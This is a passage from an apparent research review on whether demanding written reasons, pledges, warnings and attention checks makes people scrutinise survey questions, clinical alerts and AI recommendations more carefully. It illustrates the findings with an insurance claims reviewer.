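The longer introduction had no overall benefit without the pledge. About 42 per cent of the people who saw it left the page within 15 seconds, which Revilla considered too soon to have read it carefully. Wherever a motivating message appears, the people who most need it are the most likely to skip it. A one-sentence message beside the text box, like the explanations that helped in Smyth and colleagues' surveys, may be harder to skip than a page at the start of the shift.

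Pledges have also done little in more recent experiments. Katz, Virgile and colleagues (2021), in *Can you commit to this survey?*, asked 158 people in the United States open questions related to mortgages or wildfires. All 75 people who saw the pledge accepted it, but their answers were not clearly longer or more substantive. In the mortgage survey, 26 per cent of the people who had pledged said they had consulted their records, compared with 13 per cent of the others. With only about 50 people in each group, this difference could be chance. It could also be a polite fiction, since someone who has just promised to be precise may not want to admit that she guessed. Olbrich (2024), in *Essays on deliberate errors in surveys*, reports an experiment in which a pledge had no effect on several signs of inattention. (A journal published this work as *Evaluating Methods to Prevent and Detect Inattentive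 Respondents in Web Surveys* (2025).)

*Respondent commitment*, a study of a German employment survey, has the advantage of checking answers against administrative records. Its results are more promising, particularly when it compares people who accepted the pledge with people who declined it. However, conscientious people are presumably more willing to pledge, so they might have given better answers anyway. A fair comparison is between everyone who was invited to pledge and everyone who was not.

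When at least 99 per cent of people accept a pledge, many are probably clicking "yes" to reach the next page quickly. An insurer that adds a box for "I have reviewed this file" may therefore collect another perfunctory entry, and should not rely on the reviewer's honesty to prevent it. In *Commitment Requests Do Not Affect Truth-Telling in Laboratory and Online Experiments* (2023), researchers asked people to sign a declaration that they would not cheat in a game where they could lie. The declaration did not change how truthful people were, whether it appealed to ethics or mentioned sanctions.

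Paid surveys usually reward people for finishing, however well they answer. Revilla warns that payment can attract people who want only the reward. The harm this does is hard to measure because paid and unpaid respondents usually differ in other ways. Shamon and Berning (2020), in *Attention Check Items and Instructions in Online Surveys*, studied careless answering in a paid sample and an unpaid one, but the unpaid respondents had volunteered, while the researchers had selected the paid ones to fill quotas.

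Paying for correct answers seems better in principle, but acquiescence remained when Hill and Roberts tried it. The insurer would also have to find out which decisions were correct, and it could afford to do that only for a sample of files.

### Telling people that someone will check

Clifford and Jerit (2015), in *Do Attempts to Improve Respondent Attention Increase Social Desirability Bias?*, compared a pledge with other messages in an online experiment with 1,168 Americans. They told one group that researchers would check the answers for signs of careful reading and might discard the data of people who failed. Another group got the same warning with a reminder that answers were anonymous. A further group could look forward to feedback on how their opinions compared with the nation's. The survey included two attention checks, and these percentages of people passed them:

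| Message | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 64% |
| Researchers will check answers | 66% | 79% |
| Researchers will check answers, which are anonymous | 63% | 77% |
| Pledge | 46% | 76% |
| Promise of feedback | 39% | 69% |

The warning about checking raised the pass rate on the first check by 28 percentage points, more than three times as much as the pledge did. But Clifford and Jerit also told this group to expect "some very simple questions" that would test whether they were reading the instructions. People may have looked out for those questions without reading the others more carefully. The warned group also skipped fewer questions and spent longer on each, which suggests some wider effect. The group reminded of its anonymity skipped fewer questions but was no slower.

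Clifford and Jerit suspected that people who feel watched try to look good. They asked seven questions that each had a more respectable answer, including whether people had voted and whether they texted while driving. None of the messages changed the average number of respectable answers, but the pledge and the promise of feedback each added about 0.4 respectable answers among highly educated people, while less educated people gave fewer.

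Official records of voter registration and turnout helped show whether these changes made the answers more accurate. Among college graduates who had not voted, the promise of feedback increased false claims of having voted by 31 percentage points, although this estimate is imprecise because the group was small. The messages also inflated the correlation between education and registration. The true correlation was 0.15, and the survey gave 0.12 without a message and between 0.25 and 0.36 with one. Attentive people can still give false answers, and may even put some effort into choosing flattering ones.

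A reviewer who expects a supervisor to read her entries may give the answers she thinks the supervisor wants. She may agree with a tool the supervisor trusts or, if the insurer praises reviewers for catching errors, look for something to dispute. Telling her that someone will check her entries is therefore safer if she can't guess which answer that person prefers.

Paid survey interviewers resemble the reviewer more closely than respondents do, because they repeat the same task for an employer who normally can't see how they do it. Olbrich examined a German panel study that began audio-recording interviews, with respondents' consent, partly to check on interviewers. Recording substantially reduced apparently deliberate interviewer errors, which Olbrich inferred from timing data, such as questions completed faster than anyone could read them aloud. Consent was not random, but the result suggests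 that monitoring can change how people do repetitive paid work.

A slower interview is probably a better one, because reading questions aloud at a normal pace is part of an interviewer's job. A reviewer's job doesn't include keeping a claim file open for six minutes, so the insurer would need to monitor her reasons rather than her pace to get the same benefit.

### Attention checks

In 2009, Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko described what they called an instructional manipulation check. It looks like an ordinary question, but its instructions tell people to do something other than answer it in the usual way. Someone who answers it normally has probably not read the instructions. Researchers can exclude people who fail, which removes noise and makes real effects easier to detect. A simpler version tells people which answer to choose on one line of a grid.

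In Revilla's experiment, 22.6 per cent of people with the usual introduction failed the simpler kind of check. This could underestimate inattention, because people can pass by luck, and Olbrich found that large proportions probably do. The check in Revilla's survey had eight possible answers, so someone clicking at random had a one-in-eight chance of passing. If only inattentive people failed, and all of them clicked at random, about 26 per cent of the group was inattentive (22.6 / 0.875).

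Attentive people sometimes fail attention checks on purpose. In *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions*, 61 per cent of those who failed a check seemed to have done so deliberately, and some respondents found such checks controlling or annoying. Lundmark, Silber and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing types of attentiveness measures*, likewise found that some people noticed the instruction and did not follow it. The same failure rate can therefore reflect very different amounts of inattention, depending on how many failures are deliberate. If 61 per cent of the failures in Revilla's survey were also deliberate, only about 10 per cent of the group was inattentive (0.39 × 22.6 / 0.875).

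Checks may also change the behaviour they measure. Hauser and Schwarz argued in 2015 that instructional manipulation checks prompt people to think more systematically about tricky tasks that follow. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to observe people's normal level of care, but an insurer would welcome the more systematic thinking.

The closest equivalent for an AI tool is a planted recommendation that is plainly wrong, like the dangerous command that Anthropic showed its testers. A reviewer who has just missed one may check the next few files more carefully. The planted errors would have to resemble the tool's real mistakes, because otherwise she could learn to spot them and still miss real ones. Too many could also make her reject sound recommendations.

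### Warnings about answering too fast

Conrad and colleagues tested whether software could correct carelessness as it happens. If someone answered a question in less than 350 milliseconds per word (3.5 seconds for a ten-word question), a message immediately pointed out the speed and offered a chance to go back and reconsider. Without warnings, between 37 and 85 per cent of people answered at least one of seven questions too fast, depending on the experiment.

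Warnings reduced the number of overly fast answers by 10 to 24 per cent in six experiments, though one reduction fell just short of statistical significance. They worked as well around the 60th question as near the start, and equally well in a second survey a month later. Few people quit the survey in response.

To find out whether slower answers were better ones, Conrad and colleagues used the arithmetic questions from the pledge experiment. Overall, 22.6 per cent of warned people got at least six of the seven right, compared with 22.0 per cent of those who received no warning. Going back did not help much either, since people who had answered too fast and then changed their answers were no more accurate. The results varied with education:

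| Education | Warned | Not warned | Asked to pledge | Not asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 5.9% | 8.9% | 9.0% | 5.8% |
| Some college | 22.2% | 16.0% | 18.8% | 19.2% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 30.9% | 34.3% | 38.8% | 26.8% |

Conrad and colleagues reasonably explain why the warning worked in the middle group. The questions may have been easy enough for graduates to answer in a hurry and too hard for the least educated people to answer even slowly, so extra effort could help only those in between. If so, the ceiling claim is a good candidate for a warning, because the reviewer can see the evidence if she slows down to read it. A warning would not help if the tool hid the information she needed.

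However, the evidence for this explanation is thin. The improvement in the middle group had a p-value of 0.04, and with three groups to compare, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about one time in nine. The pledge's effect on graduates was much less likely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but graduates were also the group that the pledge made more likely to give respectable answers in Clifford and Jerit's experiment.

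Straightlining offers some further evidence, because the warnings did not mention it. Warnings made no significant difference to straightlining in three of four experiments. In the fourth, 6.2 per cent of people who had both the pledge and the warnings straightlined later, compared with about 12 per cent of those who had only one and 12.8 per cent of those who had neither. The combination may therefore have made people more careful in general, but nobody seems to have replicated this result. Conrad and colleagues also cite work by Zhang and Conrad in which warnings led people to write longer answers to an open question but to give more respectable answers about marijuana and exercise.

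Warnings therefore slow people down fairly reliably, but the evidence that they improve answers is weak. The threshold would also be hard to use at a claims desk. At 350 milliseconds per word, a 1,500-word file takes 8 minutes and 45 seconds, and the reviewer has only eight minutes per file. She would trigger the warning on an average file, even if she had sensibly skipped the standard clauses. The insurer could apply the threshold to the plumber's report alone, so that she would at least know what she had missed.

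### Asking for reasons occasionally

To reduce satisficing, Krosnick and Presser also recommend occasionally asking respondents to justify their answers. This seems to conflict with their own theory, because a person who satisfices on the original question can also satisfice on the request for a reason, by typing "seems right". The experiments on forced answering suggest that some people will do this.

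The recommendation makes sense if it works mainly by making respondents anticipate the question. A respondent who knows that an interviewer may ask "Why do you say that?" has a reason to think about every answer, even the many that the interviewer never questions. But when the question is routine, she knows exactly when it will come and, after a few days, what she can get away with typing.

None of the experiments on pledges, messages and warnings asked people to justify an answer, so none tests this directly. The nearest evidence comes from three of the speeding experiments, in which Conrad and colleagues warned some people only the first time they answered too fast and others every time. In the first experiment, people who got no warnings answered an average of 3.1 questions too fast, compared with 2.9 for people warned once and 2.8 for people warned every time. The difference between the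 two warned groups was not significant in any of the three experiments. One warning may be enough to make people feel watched.

This result supports asking only occasionally, but it does not show that asking every time is harmful. The people who received repeated warnings saw at most seven, too few to show whether they would learn to ignore them. Unlike a demand for reasons, a warning also requires no written response.

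The cost of writing is a stronger argument for asking occasionally. Suppose a supervisor has time to read three of the reviewer's reasons a day, and each reason takes 45 seconds to write:

| | Reason required on all 60 files | Reason required on 3 random files |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing | 45 minutes | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| Reasons that the supervisor reads | 3 | 3 |
| Chance that the supervisor reads the reason for a given decision | 5% | 5% |

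The reviewer is equally likely to have to answer for any given decision under either rule. The occasional rule saves her almost 43 minutes, or about 43 seconds per file, which she could spend on the plumber's report. When a request appears under this rule, she also knows that someone will read what she writes.

Asking for reasoning on only some files works only if the user can't predict when the tool will ask. If it asks on every twentieth of 60 files, or shows the text box before she decides, she can think hard about three files and rush the other 57. The request should therefore appear at random and only after she has entered a decision. She may then invent a justification for a careless decision, which the tool could discourage by letting her reopen the file and change her mind without penalty.

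A user who expects to be questioned may also prefer decisions that are easy to defend. Agreeing with the tool needs little defence, so she could do it more often. This is another reason to hide the supervisor's own view from her. Showing her reasons to colleagues, as some hospitals have tried, would increase the pressure on her further.

If writing itself makes people think, as Tao and colleagues hoped it would, the occasional rule, which requires written reasoning on only three files, loses that benefit on the other 57.

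An insurer could test whether expecting to be asked for a reason matters more than writing one by randomly assigning reviewers to three groups. The first group would never have to give a reason, the second would have to give one on three random files a day, and the third on all 60. The insurer would plant a few wrong recommendations and count how many each group caught. If the second group caught as many as the third, the prospect of being asked would be enough. If the second caught no more than the first, while the third caught more, the benefit would come from the writing.

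### Survey remedies and their equivalents

The survey experiments did not involve AI recommendations. In the table, "untested" marks each equivalent that rests on survey evidence or theory alone.

| Remedy | Size of effect | Side effect | Equivalent change to a reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter text | Attention closely linked to length | May omit evidence | Brief explanation with the key document beside it (untested) |
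| Pledge | At least six of seven answers right: 38.8% v. 26.8% among graduates; no benefit in some other experiments | About 0.4 more respectable answers out of seven among highly educated people | Promise at the start of a shift (untested) |
| Motivating introduction | No overall effect in Revilla's experiment | More text to skip | One sentence beside the field about who reads the reasons (untested) |
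| Payment for correct answers | Did not remove acquiescence | Requires knowing the right answers | Bonus based on a rechecked sample of files (untested) |
| Notice that someone will check | 66% v. 38% passed the first attention check | People may look out for the checks alone | Notice that a supervisor reads a random sample of reasons (untested) |
| Attention check | Detects inattention, with many errors; may prompt more thought | Annoys some people, and some fail on purpose | Planted wrong recommendation (Anthropic used one to measure vigilance; untested as a remedy) |
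| Speeding warning | 10–24% fewer answers that were too fast; no overall gain in accuracy | More respectable answers on sensitive topics | Warning when a decision comes faster than anyone could read the key document (untested) |
| Occasional request for a reason | Not measured in these experiments | May favour decisions that are easy to defend | Request on a few random files, after the decision (untested) |

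## Reasons clinicians give when an alert demands one

Suppose a doctor orders an antibiotic for a patient who already takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The two drugs together can cause bleeding, so the hospital's prescribing software shows an alert. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert, which means dismissing it and continuing. If she overrides it, many systems ask her why, and her answer is called an override reason.

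American veterans' hospitals already required clinicians to give reasons for overriding alerts in 2003, so prescribing software probably provides the longest record of people justifying their decisions to a computer at work. Most of the alerts come from fixed rules, such as a list of interacting drug pairs, rather than modern AI. A fixed rule fires whenever the same pair appears, so a doctor who had a good reason to override it last week may well have the same reason today, whereas an AI tool's mistakes are harder to predict.

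*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) lists several purposes override reasons might serve. A reason can show that the prescriber knew about the risk, which matters if the patient is harmed. It can save the pharmacist a phone call and help the hospital improve its alerts. Having to give a reason might also change the prescriber's decision. An entry such as "interaction noted" would serve only the first purpose.

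Clinicians override most alerts. Wright and colleagues found that clinicians at ten American sites overrode 91 per cent of 3.1 million drug-interaction alerts in 2016. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which the override rate ranged from 46.2 to 96.2 per cent.

Satisficing can explain why the clinicians nearly always override the alerts, even though this looks like the opposite of acquiescence. The doctor had already chosen the antibiotic when the alert appeared, so overriding it was the quickest way to finish what she was doing. The insurance reviewer's quickest option is to agree, so satisficing can produce agreement in that job.

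### Comments that nobody required

At one hospital, clinicians responding to an alert could type an optional comment. Researchers sorted 3,583 of these comments and found that 58 per cent gave a reason for overriding the alert, 28 per cent only acknowledged it, 9 per cent had no content, and just over 5 per cent were meant for someone else. Comments intended for the pharmacy did not reach it because its older software had no space to display them.

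These comments were voluntary, so they cannot show what compulsion does. It is still striking that 37 per cent of them contained neither a reason nor a message, since people who choose to write should usually have something to say. (An acknowledgement is not worthless, because it records that the doctor saw the warning.)

### Compulsory reasons

*Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug-drug interaction alerts* (Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues, 2007) examined 291,890 overrides from six veterans' medical centres. The software required a reason whenever a clinician overrode a "critical" alert, but 53 per cent of responses to these alerts were "no reason provided". Only 20 per cent of the reasons for overriding critical alerts were useful to a pharmacist checking the order. If that 20 per cent is a share of all responses, including "no reason provided", then about 43 per cent of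 the reasons clinicians did give were useful (20 / 47).

Two hospitals in Riyadh had a similar rule. A doctor who overrode an alert had to pick a reason from a menu, and then saw a box for free text. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted what doctors entered in 4.2 million overrides between June 2015 and December 2017:

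| Entry | Share of overrides |
|---|---|
| "Physician approved override" | 43.4% |
| "No overridden reason selected" | 37.7% |
| "Physician reviewed drug interaction" | 7.8% |
| "Physician clinical judgement" | 5.5% |
| Other menu options | 5.4% |
| Free text | 0.3% |

The most common entry only repeats a physician's action that the software had already recorded. The menu is at least partly responsible for this, so laziness may not fully explain it. Apart from "other", the options record who approved or reviewed the order, and none gives a medical reason. A doctor who had confirmed that her patient tolerated both drugs could explain this only in the text box.

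Hardly anyone used the optional free-text box, and 68 per cent of the entries in it were nonsense, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Because that figure covers only the few who typed anything, it does not show how often doctors would enter nonsense in a compulsory box. Wright and colleagues decided not to collect free text, partly because their earlier work had found that it sometimes contained passwords. Presumably some clinicians had mistaken the request for a login screen, which suggests that they had not read it.

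Doctors also choose "other" to avoid giving a reason. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts in primary care. Doctors chose "other" for 98 of them and gave an explanation for only 18 of those.

### How the menu shapes the record

Wright and colleagues found 177 different coded reasons at their ten sites. One site offered 100 options, while two sites offered only three. *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2024) confirms that hospitals still had no standard list.

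Half of the 177 listed reasons had nothing to do with drug interactions. A doctor dismissing a warning about warfarin might be able to choose "Patient is NOT pregnant", because many sites used one list for every kind of medication alert. Clinicians chose irrelevant reasons 84,911 times, about 4 per cent of the overrides that had a coded reason. That share probably understates careless selection, because a doctor who clicks at random will often hit a reason that sounds relevant. Wright and colleagues suspect that many users choose the top item or a random one, but they could not test for primacy because they had no data on how the lists appeared on screen.

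The recommendation to offer short, relevant lists of reasons seems sensible, but a short list alone does not get clinicians to answer. Both sites with three options made the reason optional, and clinicians gave one for 82 per cent of overrides at one site and 8 per cent at the other.

The overall ranking of reasons may also largely reflect the menu at one site, which required a reason and supplied two-thirds of all the reasons collected. "Will monitor or take precautions" and similar promises accounted for about 40 per cent of the total, although only half the sites offered them.

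A natural experiment shows more directly how much the format matters. Two inpatient prescribing systems used the same database of drug interactions, but one asked for a coded reason and the other for free text. Over a year they issued 15,636 alerts. The reasons from the two systems matched in only 46 per cent of cases. Doctors writing freely gave many reasons that the coded list lacked, and often explained why the alert was inappropriate. Their answers were much harder to count, though, because they wrote "will monitor as recommended" in 209 different ways. Because the systems were not randomly assigned, some of the mismatch may come from differences between the doctors or their patients.

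A menu can also make reasons look better than they are, because if it contains only sensible reasons, even a random click will select one. In a simulation with 20 prescribers, a redesigned alert that replaced free text with a menu produced more appropriate override reasons. The redesign also changed the timing and navigation, so the menu may not account for all of the improvement.

Many menus of override reasons include promises to do something later. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes an alert about blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors who overrode it could say that they would repeat the measurement, order a different dose, discuss the matter with the patient or review the chart, or they could choose "other". They chose one of the four promises in 661 of 742 overrides.

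A hospital can check whether a doctor kept a promise, which makes promises more useful than most other reasons. If she chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", the patient's record should soon contain another reading. Wright and colleagues suggest letting doctors order the test from the alert itself, since almost all the systems they studied only stored the promise. An insurer could similarly replace the reason "will check with plumber" with a button that sends the plumber a question, so that even a reviewer who clicked it without much thought would do something useful.

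### Poor reasons and sound decisions

The doctors in Riyadh gave almost no usable reasons, but most of their overrides seem to have been defensible. Two clinical pharmacists reviewed 307 overrides using the patients' records and judged 79 per cent appropriate. The sample contained roughly equal numbers of common and uncommon alerts. Weighting each type of alert by how often doctors overrode it raises the figure to about 87 per cent, but that estimate depends heavily on 37 alerts about duplicate drugs.

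The approval rate was below average for "new drug allergy" alerts, where the pharmacists approved only 16 of 37 overrides and a wrong decision can cause anaphylactic shock. Alsaidan and colleagues did not match each reason to its decision, so we cannot tell whether doctors who typed "CCCC" chose worse treatments than those who explained themselves.

Slight and colleagues judged 158 of the 496 overrides they reviewed, about 32 per cent, to be inappropriate, even though doctors had usually chosen a plausible reason such as "will monitor as recommended". In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29.4 to 100 per cent. That range is so wide that a hospital cannot infer from a high override rate that its doctors are careless. A software company likewise cannot infer carelessness from a high approval rate.

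Some alerts do not deserve a thoughtful reply, and a doctor who types a single letter to dismiss a repeated warning may be using her attention well. In Riyadh, a doctor prescribing nine milligrams of warfarin had to combine tablets of different strengths, and the software could then warn her several times that she was prescribing the same drug twice. Duplicate-drug warnings made up 80 per cent of all alerts there, and inpatient doctors received 323 alerts for every 100 drugs they ordered.

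When clinicians see alerts repeatedly, it is hard to tell this kind of good sense from habituation. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, a study covering 18 months at one hospital, found larger increases in overrides among doctors who received more alerts. These doctors may have stopped reading the alerts or learned which ones were usually wrong.

### What irritated comments reveal

Doctors sometimes use free-text override reasons to complain about alerts, and these complaints can help identify faulty ones. At one institution, a student reading overrides noticed strong frustration with particular alerts in some of the comments. Researchers investigated and found that some of the rules behind those alerts were broken.

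Aaron, McEvoy and Ray (2019), in *Cranky comments*, then examined whether comments could reveal faulty rules more generally. The number of comments on a rule did not predict whether it was faulty, but strongly negative comments were associated with faults. They recommend that hospitals monitor the comments routinely. A menu without a suitable option would have hidden these complaints, as would deleting rude answers as low-quality data.

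An alert may be medically sound but fire at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that tells hospital staff to verify a new patient's medication list. Pharmacists and physicians share this job, and the alert fires if a physician opens the list before the pharmacists have finished. A physician who overrides it with "not my job" has given an accurate reason, even if it sounds unhelpful.

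Doctors who complain that an alert is inaccurate are not always right. In one hospital's intensive care units, doctors gave "inaccurate warning" as their reason for 1 per cent of overrides. Reviewers examined 93 of these overrides, all involving serious dose, allergy or interaction alerts, and judged 61 appropriate. Such a complaint is therefore a good reason to inspect the rule behind an alert before deciding whether to switch it off.

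Language models may save time in reading thousands of comments. *Why do users override alerts?* used one to summarise 3,919 comments about eight alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The researchers first removed comments that were a single character or contained "na", "ok" or signs of a password. This makes sense when looking for faults, but the remaining comments cannot show how often doctors fill the box without thinking. An insurer should keep both sets, using the remaining comments to look for errors in its tool and the removed ones to look for perfunctory compliance.

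### Reasons that colleagues can read

Accountable justification is a stronger version of the prompt. If a doctor goes against a guideline, the software prompts for a written reason and displays it in the patient's record, where colleagues can see it. Researchers tested it on antibiotic prescriptions for coughs, colds and other infections that antibiotics don't help. The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, suggests that doctors who overprescribe may already know the guidelines, in which case more teaching would have limited effect.

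A pilot trial, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, shows why a comparison group is needed. Prescribing for these infections fell from 24.7 per cent of visits in the year before the trial to 5.2 per cent during it. It fell whether or not doctors received the accountable justification prompt, which had no significant effect. Without a comparison group, the fall might have been attributed to the prompt. All the doctors had completed a training module beforehand, which may explain some of the fall.

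The pilot was also too small to rule out a useful effect. The review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* gives the pilot's odds ratio as 0.98, where 1 means no effect, with a plausible range of 0.42 to 2.29. In the larger trial, which Meeker and colleagues published in 2016, inappropriate prescribing fell by 7.0 percentage points more with accountable justification than without it, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 9.1 points.

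This is the best evidence from medical practice that demanding a reason can change decisions, but it does not show that doctors thought harder. They may have changed their decisions to avoid embarrassment, or just to avoid typing. The prompt depended on the diagnosis, so a doctor could also have avoided it by recording a different diagnosis, much as survey respondents learn to avoid answers that lead to more questions.

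Brown, Zelch and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions*, examined 560 justifications that doctors gave when an alert asked for a reason. The justifications came from three pilot studies in Chicago that aimed to reduce opioid prescriptions, risky medication use by older patients, and unnecessary tests. Doctors could leave the box blank, but the software then added "No justification was given" to the record.

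Doctors wrote something 64 per cent of the time and otherwise accepted this public admission. The rate ranged from 76 per cent for opioids to 21 per cent for unnecessary tests. Perhaps doctors felt that an opioid prescription needed more defence, or expected nobody to read a note about a test.

The justifications averaged 28.7 characters, or about five words. Three physicians rated how appropriate each one was and classed 65 per cent as "uncertain". For an opioid prescription, they rated "kidney stone" uncertain but "inoperable chronic pancreatitis" appropriate. They judged the text alone, so "uncertain" means that a colleague could not tell from the note whether the prescription was sound.

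Visible reasons can be short and uninformative, but requiring them in the antibiotic trial changed what doctors did. The comparison is loose because the studies involved different decisions. Still, the prospect of having to give a reason may matter more than the reason itself, as it may when surveys ask for reasons only occasionally. If so, the quality of the written reasons is a poor measure of the prompt's benefit, because doctors gave no reasons for the orders they abandoned.

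Accountable justification demands a reason only from doctors who reject the recommendation, so it pushes everyone towards accepting it. This is helpful when the recommendation is nearly always right, as with antibiotics for a cold. It is riskier with a fallible AI tool. Suppose an insurer requires a visible reason only for disagreement, and this halves disagreement whether the tool is right or wrong. These invented figures show the result for 1,000 claims:

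| | Tool's errors caught | Correct advice rejected | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool wrong on 20 claims, no reason required | 12 | 40 | 48 |
| Tool wrong on 20 claims, reason required | 6 | 20 | 34 |
| Tool wrong on 100 claims, no reason required | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| Tool wrong on 100 claims, reason required | 30 | 20 | 90 |

The prompt reduces wrong decisions when the tool makes few mistakes and increases them when it makes many. In both cases, reviewers catch half as many of the tool's errors as they would without the prompt. An insurer could avoid this pressure to agree by requiring a reason for agreement too, but its reviewers would then have to write a reason for every file.

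## Experiments that make AI users justify or rate their decisions

Hospital records contain what doctors typed, but they rarely show whether having to type it changed their decisions. Experimenters can test this by planting errors in AI advice and requiring some randomly chosen users to give reasons. Tao and colleagues did this in a data science course at an American university.

Students spent up to 20 minutes writing a short proposal for analysing educational data. The language model GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references. The others recommended an irrelevant data source, drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, or proposed a structure that didn't suit a proposal. An on-screen note warned that AI content can include mistakes.

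The main comparison was between two randomly assigned groups. In one, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and in the other, 64 students also had to write a brief reason for every decision.

| | No reasons required | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

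Students who had to give reasons accepted each of the four flawed suggestions significantly less often. They accepted sound suggestions slightly more often, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Fewer of them accepted every suggestion, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.068).

That drop explains only part of the improvement. Without the requirement, students who did not accept everything must have accepted about 49 per cent of the flawed suggestions (0.31 × 100 + 0.69 × 49 ≈ 65). If the requirement had only cut the share who accepted everything from 31 to 16 per cent, overall acceptance of flawed suggestions would have fallen from 65 to about 57 per cent. It fell to 41 per cent, so the other students must have become more selective too.

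A third group of 62 students used a tool more like a commercial writing assistant, which let them accept all the suggestions, reject them all or accept some. Because a configuration error stopped anyone who chose "some" from selecting more than one suggestion, Tao and colleagues used only this group's first choice. In this group, 32 per cent chose to accept everything, compared with 31 per cent of students who made eight separate decisions without giving reasons, so extra clicks alone did not seem to help. But with groups this small, separate decisions could plausibly lower the true rate by more than 15 points.

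### What the students wrote

The reasons were often poor. Students who accepted all eight suggestions usually wrote short, superficial reasons and sometimes repeated the same one for several suggestions. Among all students, the most common reason for accepting a flawed suggestion was a vague endorsement such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Other students applied a general rule ("extra evidence always nice") or repeated the benefits claimed in the AI's output.

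Students who had to give reasons and accepted everything took a median of about two minutes over all eight decisions, compared with nearly five for the rest of their group. Students who gave no reasons and did not accept everything also took about two minutes. A student could therefore have spent two minutes giving eight perfunctory reasons or doing some real selection without writing anything down, so time is a poor measure of thought here, as it was in the speeding experiments.

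Reasons for rejecting flawed suggestions were not much more reliable. Some students wrote "Not really necessary" for all four. A researcher checking for repeated answers would call this careless, but all four decisions were correct. The students may have judged each suggestion and not bothered to explain, or they may have rejected all four because they disliked extra work.

A student could correctly reject the invented theory without noticing the error. Only 14 students mentioned a factual error when they rejected it. Another 18 rejected it solely because it contradicted their argument or seemed irrelevant. Someone who rejects evidence because it contradicts her argument would also reject a real study that did so. In an insurer's records, her rejection of the invented theory would look just as good as that of a student who had checked the reference.

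Tao and colleagues note that the students who caught the fabrication often drew on what they already knew about learning. Requiring a reason gave them a chance to use that knowledge but could not provide it to students who lacked it. Similarly, a reviewer who has never seen a marine insurance policy may write a sincere and thoughtful reason for approving a bad recommendation about a yacht.

### Becoming choosier or becoming warier

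People can accept fewer flawed suggestions because they have become better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, or because they have become suspicious of all suggestions. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell things apart, separates these two explanations.

Suppose each suggestion gives a student an impression of its quality. Sound suggestions make a better impression on average than unsound ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The student accepts any suggestion whose impression is above some cutoff. Raising the cutoff leads her to accept fewer suggestions of both kinds, whereas getting better at judging quality makes the two sets of impressions overlap less.

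The distance between the average impressions, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). If both sets of impressions follow bell curves with the same spread,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here a hit is accepting a sound suggestion and a false alarm is accepting a flawed one. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1.

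| | z for sound suggestions | z for flawed suggestions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons required | z(0.81) = 0.88 | z(0.65) = 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Reasons required | z(0.86) = 1.08 | z(0.41) = −0.23 | 1.31 |

With a d′ of 0.49, a randomly chosen sound suggestion would seem better than a randomly chosen flawed one about 64 per cent of the time. With a d′ of 1.31, this rises to about 82 per cent. Students who gave reasons accepted 41 per cent of flawed suggestions and 86 per cent of sound ones. If they had only become warier, d′ would have stayed at 0.49, and accepting 41 per cent of flawed suggestions would have meant accepting only about 60 per cent of sound ones.

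These values are only illustrative because they pool students who may have had different cutoffs. For example, two students could each have a d′ of 1 while one accepts 98 per cent of sound suggestions and 84 per cent of flawed ones, and the other accepts 50 and 16 per cent. Their pooled rates would be 74 and 50 per cent, which give a d′ of only 0.64. A requirement that made students' cutoffs more alike could therefore raise the pooled d′ without improving anyone's judgment. This may have happened here, because fewer students accepted everything when they had to give reasons.

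Tao and colleagues also found better discrimination between sound and flawed suggestions in their own statistical model, which allows for differences in how readily students accept suggestions. A student's odds of accepting a sound suggestion were about 2.9 times her odds of accepting a flawed one when she gave no reasons, and about 16 times when she gave reasons.

The experiment cannot show whether this improvement came from writing reasons, from the extra time, or from the hint that some suggestions deserved doubt. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than students would normally see. At that rate, it took about eight written reasons to prevent a student from accepting one flawed suggestion (1 / (0.5 × 0.24)). If only one suggestion in 20 were flawed and the requirement worked equally well, it would take about 83. Among students who did not accept everything, those who gave reasons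 spent roughly 22 seconds longer on each suggestion, so 83 reasons would add about half an hour. An insurer might accept that delay to prevent one wrongly denied claim, but a student correcting a draft might not.

### Questions about an AI's plan

A prompt can direct users to a particular weakness, whereas an open request for a reason leaves them to decide what to think about. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested directed prompts on AI plans, the lists of steps that some tools show for complicated jobs.

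They asked 214 people to review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. The plans for three of the tasks contained a deliberate error, which the draft repeated. One plan had an incorrect step, one lacked an essential step, and one included irrelevant steps. After an initial look, participants met one of four screens, depending on their group:

- The "assumptions" group picked a step and said what the AI had assumed in choosing it. They could select an answer or write their own.
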